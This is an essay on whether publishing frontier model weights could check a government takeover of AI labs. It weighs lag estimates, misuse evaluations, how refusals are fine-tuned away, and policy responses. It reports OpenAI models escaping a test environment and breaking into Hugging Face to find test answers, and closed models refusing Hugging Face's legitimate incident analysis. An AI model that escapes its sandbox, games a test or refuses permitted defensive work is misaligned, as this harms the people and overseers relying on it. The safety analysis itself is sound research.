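| Months after publication | Merged lab | Published model, unchanged | Published model, improved at 0.3 | Independent open developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | −3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 3.6 | 6 |

Improving the published model extends its useful life a little. The independent developers catch up with the improved version after about 8.6 months, when t − 6 = 0.3t. By the end of the year, the best open model is six months behind the merged lab, as it would have been without publication.

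Publication would have a lasting effect if the independent developers could use the published model to stay, say, three months behind the merged lab from then on. The obvious way to try is distillation, which Amodei says takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. With the weights, the independent developers could generate as much training data as their chips allowed, and no company could cut them off. But distillation mostly helps a developer approach the level of the model it copies from, and the published model would not improve. To remain three months behind, the developers would also need access to the merged lab's later models.

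A merged lab might refuse to sell that access. The independent developers could then fall further behind, which would increase L. If they ended up 12 months behind instead of six, the published model would stay ahead of their own for about twice as long. So the more tightly the state restricts access to later models, the more outsiders gain from publication.

Nobody knows in advance when a substitute will arrive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) allows for this in a mathematical model of whether a lab should release a powerful system. In the model, each group that lacks access finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate of λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the released system gives a group capability q, the release adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group could expect to have at that date anyway. The average wait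 for a substitute, 1/λ, takes the place of L.

In Commey's baseline, skilled adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute, and dispersed defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, release adds about 39 percent of q for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. After three years, it adds about 6 and 12 percent. These waiting times are assumptions, and Commey compares release policies in general, without a government takeover. Each waiting time reflects several routes to a substitute, including theft, distillation, access through intermediaries and competitors' releases. Consolidation could close several of these routes at once. If that doubled the adversaries' average wait, release would add 62 percent of q after a year instead of 39.

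Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. For them λ is close to zero, so release adds nearly all of q. Against these attackers, publication gives up much more than a few months' head start, unless somebody else is about to release an equally capable open model.

### Uses for which an old model is enough

Defenders of publication can reply that most uses do not require the best model. A published model can still do next year everything it does today. In the OpenRouter data, Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, but its share of role-play took seven months to halve and its share of translation did not decline. Translators apparently had little reason to move to newer models. If the public mainly needs AI for work like translation, one published generation could keep it from depending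 on a state lab for a long time.

Even jhallard's essay accepts that armed forces often value reliability over the newest technology, except in cyberwarfare and scenario planning, where small advantages in intelligence compound quickly. A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, argues that countries such as North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but with their armed forces and hackers they could do a great deal with open models that are a year behind.

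This reply is strong if a government wanted to keep a particular capability out of private or foreign hands, because the published model makes that capability permanently available. It is weaker if the government wanted a military lead. An old model keeps its ability to find software flaws, but defenders with a newer model may already have fixed many of the flaws it can find.

### Publishing one after another

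If one publication brings independent developers closer to the frontier for a few months, several labs could extend that period by publishing in turn. Suppose three frontier labs released their best models at months 0, 4 and 8, while independent developers trailed by six months as before. They would be closer to the frontier than usual until month 14, compared with month 6 after a single release. The spacing matters more than the number of labs, because three labs of similar ability publishing on the same day would help independent developers little more than one would.

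But spaced releases require labs that are still free to publish in month 4 and month 8. The first release would alert the government, which could immediately move against the remaining labs. If all the leading labs were merged at the same time, no American lab would be left to make the next release.

Foreign labs could keep publishing but might not want to. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay by a supporter of open models, argues that companies release weights partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of them. It expresses doubt that a Chinese lab would release a model that beat Claude or GPT, and notes that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. If this is right, outsiders can rely on foreign labs to narrow the gap but probably not to close it. The essay also casts doubt on the toy example's assumption that open developers will keep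 up, since training is becoming more expensive and the releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves.

Forethought proposes a rule that would apply to each new generation of models. The leading project would have to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. As the leader advanced, it would have to sell stronger models, which would limit its lead. But a government would have to enforce the rule, so a company could not rely on it against a government that owned the leading project and wanted to keep its lead.

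### A model that can do research

The one-generation argument assumes that outsiders cannot use the published model to make a much better one. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, Aguirre (2025) expects this assumption to fail for artificial general intelligence, because such a system could improve its own basic architecture without human help, within years or less. He considers this a reason never to release one. It would also matter to anyone hoping to defeat consolidation, because outsiders who downloaded the model would have a system that could do AI research for them.

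In the toy example, the outsiders' speed would then rise from 0.3 to, say, 0.9. The merged lab would have the same model and probably far more chips to run it on, so its own speed might double to 2. After a year the lab would be at 24 and the outsiders at 10.8, a gap of 13.2 months of progress at the lab's old pace. That is larger than the original gap of 8.4 months, even though the outsiders would be improving three times as fast as before. Whether automated AI research would narrow the difference in speed depends largely on how much computing power each side has.

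A government that had merged the labs to slow down would face a different problem. If it held its own lab to a speed of 0.2 while outsiders with the published model advanced at 0.9, the outsiders would be 8.4 months ahead after a year. The government would then have to give up the slowdown or find a way to slow the outsiders too.

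## The argument that publication does harm and invites stricter control

A company that publishes its best model to keep a government from controlling it also gives the model to criminals and terrorists. If some of them use it to do serious damage, officials will have a better case for control, and probably more public support. Researchers have tested parts of the first claim, that published models spread dangerous capability. The second claim, that the damage would lead to the control the publisher feared, is mostly inference. Scott Alexander comes closest to making it when he forecasts that governments will ban open weights after a first serious incident, but he is not writing about takeovers of labs.

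### Why safeguards do not survive publication

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to comply. This takes little training because the dangerous knowledge is already in the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers can also delete filtering code that comes with a model, and can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to do any of this, but one person who has both can share the result with everyone else, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own GLM models, wrote that framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

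Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. The framework notes that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a business that adapts a model to its own work may make it less safe without noticing.

Nobody can monitor copies of a published model on private machines, so after an attack there are no developer logs to search. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a fix, but someone misusing the old version has no reason to install it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of these options as permanent.

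The main remaining obstacle to misuse is hardware. According to the framework, misuse of the largest open models is likely to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. This reduces the risk somewhat, but people can rent the chips, and they need less expertise once someone else has released a modified version.

A lab that published its weights under threat of a takeover would lose more protection than most open developers do, because it would have designed its safeguards for a closed service, as Anthropic did with Fable's classifiers.

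### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their attempt. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model still did about as well on general science questions.

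They then trained it to cause harm. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist practice material. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver must break into a program or decode a message.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and OpenAI had rated its closed model o3 below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored roughly the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Hacking practice barely improved its results, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any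 of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the version fine-tuned for misuse below High in both biology and hacking.

This is better evidence than most because it concerns the model an attacker would build rather than the one the developer released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. OpenAI did not put rival open models through the same training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. It may also have understated the risk, because its hacking exercises included no undiscovered flaws in real software and a patient attacker could build better tools around the model than the researchers did.

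The reassuring result also depended on OpenAI's choice to release gpt-oss, which was weaker than the company's best model. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. A lab that published the leading model could not argue that its release added little, since no other open model would match it. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases that each add a little can still reach a dangerous level.

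### Safeguards built into the weights

Researchers are trying to make safeguards that an attacker cannot easily train away. The most intuitive method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biology and roughly halving several biology datasets. The effect was hard to detect, because with refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without these cuts.

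*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on earlier work suggesting that heavier filtering makes a model resist later fine-tuning on the missing material. Two models can contain the same information but respond differently to fine-tuning, depending on the mathematical form of their weights. The researchers changed that form in an unfiltered model and, using little compute, reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

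Even defences that do resist fine-tuning may not delay an attacker for long. *Open Technical Problems* observes that a model might withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but those steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Defences are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models under common rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which supports investment in such safeguards, calls them promising but early-stage.

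Amodei is somewhat hopeful too. His July statement for Anthropic mentions the company's research with AE Studio on training models in modules as a possible way to make open models safer. But developers have to build in most of these protections during training. A lab that had never planned to publish, and then decided to do so within days, would have to release its model as it was.

### What open models could do in 2026

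Open models' hacking ability has grown quickly since the gpt-oss tests. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for hacking a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

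The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route in. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access.

The same tests give a rough idea of what publishing a leading closed model would have added that month. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best models managed to run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes ran these tests without the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the American models have, and publishing the weights would make that unprotected version available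 to everyone.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the broadest recent comparison of open models in biology. Reflection AI tested Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 others on four sets of specialist questions.

| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
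| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen questions, and the lowest score was 48.3 percent. On 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent, Beam 65 percent and gpt-oss 61 percent. None of the other ten refused more than 36 percent, so an attacker would hardly need to remove the safeguards from most leading open models.

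### Measured and feared uplift

Test scores describe the model, but the danger depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Reflection AI also ran a small trial with 20 participants who had no scientific education, giving ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using only their assigned model. An expert scored each plan against a list, written by specialists, of 14 things that a workable plan must contain.

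Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

That conclusion is reasonable for the typical participant. The trial had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly, but scores cannot fall below zero, so someone who scored zero with a model's help got no measurable benefit from it. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss. That participant might have done well without a model, but if one novice in ten can get that far with one, a model downloaded by millions is a serious problem. A group of ten is far too small to show which is true. The trial also did not fine-tune the models for misuse, and it involved no laboratory work, where a good written plan may still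 fail.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains why results like these don't establish one general level of risk. People working alone gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information may be worth more to them. States gain least relative to what they can already do, though even a modest improvement could matter a great deal when combined with their specialists and laboratories. The review also warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory experiments.

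So the measured uplift for biological weapons is small, uncertain and mostly limited to written tasks. Reflection AI's trial did not attempt to measure the uplift that people fear, which is how much a model fine-tuned to help would add to what a capable group with a laboratory could do. Hacking tests are closer to real harm, because attacking a simulated network takes much the same skills as attacking a real one, and neither requires a laboratory.

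### Misuse on record

*Removing Information Content* notes that people already misuse open models to make deepfakes, and Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. These harms are real, but far less severe than the mass-casualty attacks that dominate the debate.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a 2026 break-in by closed models. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI reduced their refusals and gave them a series of test problems. On July 11 the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to look for the answers. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI confirmed that the intruders were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model.

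An open model helped with the defence. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial models to analyse the attack and submitted large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords to an outside company.

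The incident shows that keeping weights closed does not prevent serious accidents, and that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence about criminals who use open weights. OpenAI could confirm the source because it was running the models. If a criminal had used a downloaded model, no company would have had the records to identify the source.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

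Supporters of open models treat the Hugging Face case as typical. The July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that defenders with models comparable to the attackers' can detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams with access to a model will find and fix more flaws. Amodei agrees with much of the letter, but it seems at least as likely to him that broad access will help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with the Covid vaccines.

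The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The letter's argument is about computer security, where defenders can use a model to find a flaw and release a fix the same week. If the threat were a new virus, researchers might design a vaccine quickly with AI, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. A published model therefore seems much more likely to favor the attacker in biology than in computing.

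Some computer systems are also much harder to patch than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes software such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates, from the systems that run power grids and water plants. Operators often can't interrupt those systems to update them, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists, so known flaws can stay unfixed for years. Giving everyone the same model helps attackers of such systems more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders may be unable to fix the flaws even if they find them all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) adds that defenders cannot yet fully trust AI tools inside the systems most likely to be attacked. It also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that offence has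 the advantage, at least in the short term.

The letter's argument also works best for models that trail the frontier. UK AISI points out that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. In July, the institute estimated this gap at four to seven months for hacking. Alexander also relies on the gap when he plays down the danger of open models escaping human control, since more advanced closed models would have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. A lab that suddenly published the leading model would eliminate this preparation time.

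Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that a developer can also equip defenders by giving its strongest model only to organisations it trusts. This keeps their head start, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face is a well-known company with an obvious need, yet the closed models it turned to refused much of the work.

### The case against publishing mass-casualty capability

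Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. They accept that open weights bring clear benefits and can help safety research, but they object to releasing the weights of models above a certain level of capability. They argue that rivals can deter states, which have cities and armies to lose. Because terrorists are less predictable, the only reliable protection against them is to keep them from getting the means to attack.

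Lack of expertise has helped protect the public from mass-casualty attacks. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with an expert AI adviser could do far more harm, especially with a pathogen, which would multiply after release. They therefore propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. For less capable models, they would have developers weigh risks and benefits case by case.

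They even think publishing such a model could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because a state is much less likely than a terrorist group to use a biological weapon. They think a lab can't plausibly be secured against the most capable foreign spies without crippling it, but they do want labs secured against terrorists and against employees who would release weights on principle. An engineer who uploads a model to thwart a takeover is much like those employees.

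The "expert-level" threshold is hard to apply because the result depends on how it is measured. If it means beating experts on written tests, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison have passed it, at least on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Yet 17 of the 20 novices in Reflection AI's trial produced nothing that scored above zero. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a better measure, testing whether amateurs in a controlled setting can make powerful biological or cyber weapons with a model's help. By that standard, the case for banning today's open models is weak, though a trial with 20 people and no laboratory work cannot settle the matter.

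Missing evidence matters more when a decision is irreversible. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told a committee of the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, would help moderately resourced states to develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of a closed model can tolerate such doubts for a while, because it can watch for trouble and restrict access later. Z.AI and Concordia AI conclude that open releases need a wider margin of safety, but a lab that rushed to publish the leading model's weights would have almost no margin.

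Hendrycks and colleagues do not want consolidation either. They prefer light regulation to nationalization, and they reject an American "Manhattan Project" for AI because China would probably try to sabotage it. Their argument does not support a government takeover of the labs, but it gives even opponents of a takeover good reason not to publish weights.

### How a government might respond to an incident

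In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that people dislike preparing for disasters and overreact once the first one arrives, citing the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. He predicts that criminals will use open models to hack people, causing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then panic and ban open weights. He expects the same with biology. He argues that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to cause a ban.

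He also gives the best objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a very large attack might become possible before any small one has served as a warning. He answers that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would get the public's attention. The objection is stronger if a lab publishes the leading model, because capability would then reach the public in one jump instead of gradually.

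The June order against Anthropic supports the idea that officials can act fast, since they did not wait for anyone to use the bypass in an attack. The Hugging Face case supports Alexander less than he suggests. Two months after that serious break-in, the legal scholars and AI researchers discussing a ban on open weights were still only predicting one. Closed models carried out the break-in, so a ban on open ones would have been an odd response. But a future attack might be hard to trace to open weights too, because investigators would have to establish that the attacker used AI, and then which model, without any developer's logs.

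If a ban did come, its target would matter a great deal to a lab that had published to avoid a takeover.

The publisher is the easiest person for the government to punish, as Phil Zimmermann and *The Progressive* both found. Punishment doesn't remove the copies already in circulation, but it discourages others from publishing. Officials could also be tempted to take control of the remaining labs. If one lab has released a dangerous model to escape supervision, the others might do the same, and taking control of them is the surest way to prevent it.

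In the earlier arithmetic, publication left the government with only A, the value of everything a takeover brings other than an exclusive model, to weigh against the drawbacks, C. With A at 20 and C at 50, a takeover was not worthwhile. Suppose somebody then uses the published model in a deadly attack. Preventing the next release becomes more valuable, which raises A to 40, and public opposition weakens, which lowers C to 30. The takeover is worthwhile again, even though the government still has no exclusive model to gain.

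Officials could instead target the businesses that use or host open models, which is closest to what they have discussed. Amodei's statement responded to reports that some were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. He opposes it partly because the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an American ban on open models would leave the field to China and make the world less safe, since foreign models would keep spreading. Both objections weaken the case for a ban, but a frightened government might impose one anyway, and it could be announced quickly.

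The same objections apply to a takeover meant to prevent misuse. If the model used in a deadly attack had come from China, nationalizing American labs would do little to prevent the next attack. But if an American lab had published a model well ahead of every other open model, officials would have fewer doubts about whom to blame.

The broadest response would be to control large-scale computing. Hendrycks and colleagues already want governments to license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect data centres and have chips report their location, much as states track enriched uranium. They propose this to keep chips from terrorists and hostile states, but after an attack officials could use the same system to decide which companies may train large models. The government would then supervise the next model of every lab, including labs that had published nothing. These controls would do less against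 the original danger, because a terrorist who wants advice from a model that is already public needs only a few chips for a few hours.

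## How quickly a published model falls behind

In the toy example, independent open developers trail the closed frontier by six months, so they would match a published model about six months after its release. Measurements of this lag from 2026 range from just over three months to about seven, depending mostly on which skills the researchers tested and what they counted as catching up.

### Measurements of the gap

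The broadest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model. Epoch measured the gap for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and counting the time since the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points lower than the leading model, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

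The words "not significantly better" make this a lenient test. A model's score is an estimate that would shift with a slightly different set of benchmark results, so Epoch repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, against 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Their margins of error overlap so much that K2.6 would probably pass. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew to six months.

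Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. By this measure, open models have fallen slightly further behind.

Open models have gained on closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open model with the closed models that perform about as well and compares their release dates. The institute used 70 short tasks, some suited to a technical person with no security training and others to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February, a gap of four months. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released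 between January and September 2025.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. The estimate comes from a fit to data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models do. If the leading closed model manages 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly does, the leading open model manages tasks of about seven hours.

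Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and Epoch's figures don't show the gap closing.

Two later measurements from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are less favorable to open developers. In September, open models trailed by about seven months on a test made up of questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking benchmarks, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

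### Why the figures differ

| Measurement | Skills covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
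| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread reflects real differences between skills. Open models seem to do relatively well on short, self-contained problems and less well on tasks that require carrying out a long plan. AISI cautions that it has few simulated networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a plan going.

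The measured lag also depends on when counting starts. Suppose one closed model leads from August until a better one appears in November, and an open model matches the August model the following April. Epoch counts from November, when that level stopped being the frontier, and gets five months. Counting from August, when a closed model first reached that level, gives eight.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because an open model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out and grows until the next open release. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag at its smallest, while Epoch averages the lag over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also compares release dates, using a different index of benchmark results. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index and had matched GPT-5.4, an earlier leader, after 3.4 months. But it was well behind the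 current leader, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 and had come out eight days before the data were collected.

Which measure a government would care about depends on its purpose. If it wants to keep a capability from the public, the number of months before an open model has that capability matters most. If it wants a military lead, open models' distance from the current frontier matters more, and a single strong closed release can increase that distance immediately.

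### What benchmark scores miss

Epoch thinks its estimate may make open models look better than they are. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. A published frontier model would come from a lab that does less of this tuning, so it might beat the existing open models by more than the public scores suggest.

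An average across many benchmarks can hide large gaps between open and closed models on particular kinds of work. Mozilla reports a test in which a model must find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, the word fragments that models read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent of them, and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 percent. That difference would matter a lot to someone analysing a large collection of documents.

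Scores also leave out price, on which open models do better. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could try about 70 times with the open model for the price of one run with the closed one, which helps when a single success is enough. A published frontier model would not have this advantage, since it would cost about as much to run as it did in its developer's data centres.

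### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI came unusually close to the frontier in July 2026 with an open model, Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company launched the model on July 16 and released its weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). The model contains 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them at a time. This reduces the calculation needed for each answer, but the computer still has to hold all the experts in memory.

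In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company concedes that K3's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that it beat every other model tested. The comparisons that Mozilla collected, most of them run by the developers themselves, show how uneven the gap was:

- In writing website code, K3 ranked first among all models, open or closed.
- On a test of work in a computer's command line, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
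- On real software-engineering problems, it scored 81.2 against 86.6 for Fable 5.
- On professional work graded by experts, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which means that graders would prefer its answer about 63 percent of the time.

K3 was much further behind the best closed models in the hacking tests that the British and American institutes ran before the weights came out. By September 1, according to Mozilla, the best open model was 5 ECI points behind the best closed one. Epoch had found an average gap of 8 points in the spring.

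K3 also helps to show how long a published American model might have kept its lead. If on June 9 Anthropic had posted the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, K3 would have made the published model unnecessary for website code seven weeks later, so the public would have gained that skill less than two months early. The published model would still have been better than K3 at expert office work. For hacking, it would probably have been the strongest open model until at least mid-October, more than four months after publication, because GLM-5.3 had by then reached only the level of closed models from April or earlier.

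Along with the K3 model, Moonshot released a technical report on its training and three pieces of the software behind it, including a system that runs large numbers of practice environments for AI agents, according to a company statement carried by 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. The company also says its new methods yield about 2.5 times as much capability per unit of compute as it got with Kimi K2. Other developers can use that information in their own models. A lab that rushed out its weights before a takeover would probably not have time to write such a report.

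### Distillation from a lab that stops selling

All these figures were measured while closed labs were selling access to their best models, which allowed open developers to distil them. If a merged lab served only the government, open developers could no longer distil its models. They could still distil from one another and from foreign closed models, but they would learn less because those models are weaker. The gap would probably grow, though none of these measurements separates the effect of distillation from open developers' own progress. K3's new architecture suggests that Moonshot, at least, does not depend on copying alone. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, open models would slow down soon after reaching the level of the last public model, but if it accounts for little, the gap might stay near four to seven months.

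Publishing a model would reduce the effects of consolidation only until other models reached its level. Developers would get more from the weights than from paid access, because they could see the probability the model gives to every possible next token and all the intermediate reasoning that a company might hide from customers.

Access would also depend on why the government took over the labs. A government that wanted their revenue would keep selling access, while one that wanted to prevent misuse or keep a military lead might not. The arrangement of late June, when the government let more than a hundred approved companies and agencies use Mythos, falls between the two. Distillation would be harder under such a system because the lab would know its customers, but it would still be possible.

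Secrecy would also make the gap hard to measure. Epoch scores a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it. A lab that published no results would drop out of the index, and the best open model might then appear to be at the frontier while trailing the government's model by a year. Outsiders who had relied on published weights to preserve a balance of power would have no good way to check whether the balance had held.

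### Improvement after release

After a model is published, anyone with the weights can add to the training that follows pretraining, the costly first stage in which a model learns to predict text. This later training includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success on practice tasks.

Training after pretraining can add a great deal to a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Epoch's scores, 129 for a late version of GPT-4o and 147 for o3, show a slightly smaller rise. By either measure, the gain from better later training was more than twice the average gap between open and closed models.

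Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in between to training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason step by step. If GPT-4's weights had been public throughout, people outside OpenAI who knew how could in principle have made many of the same gains.

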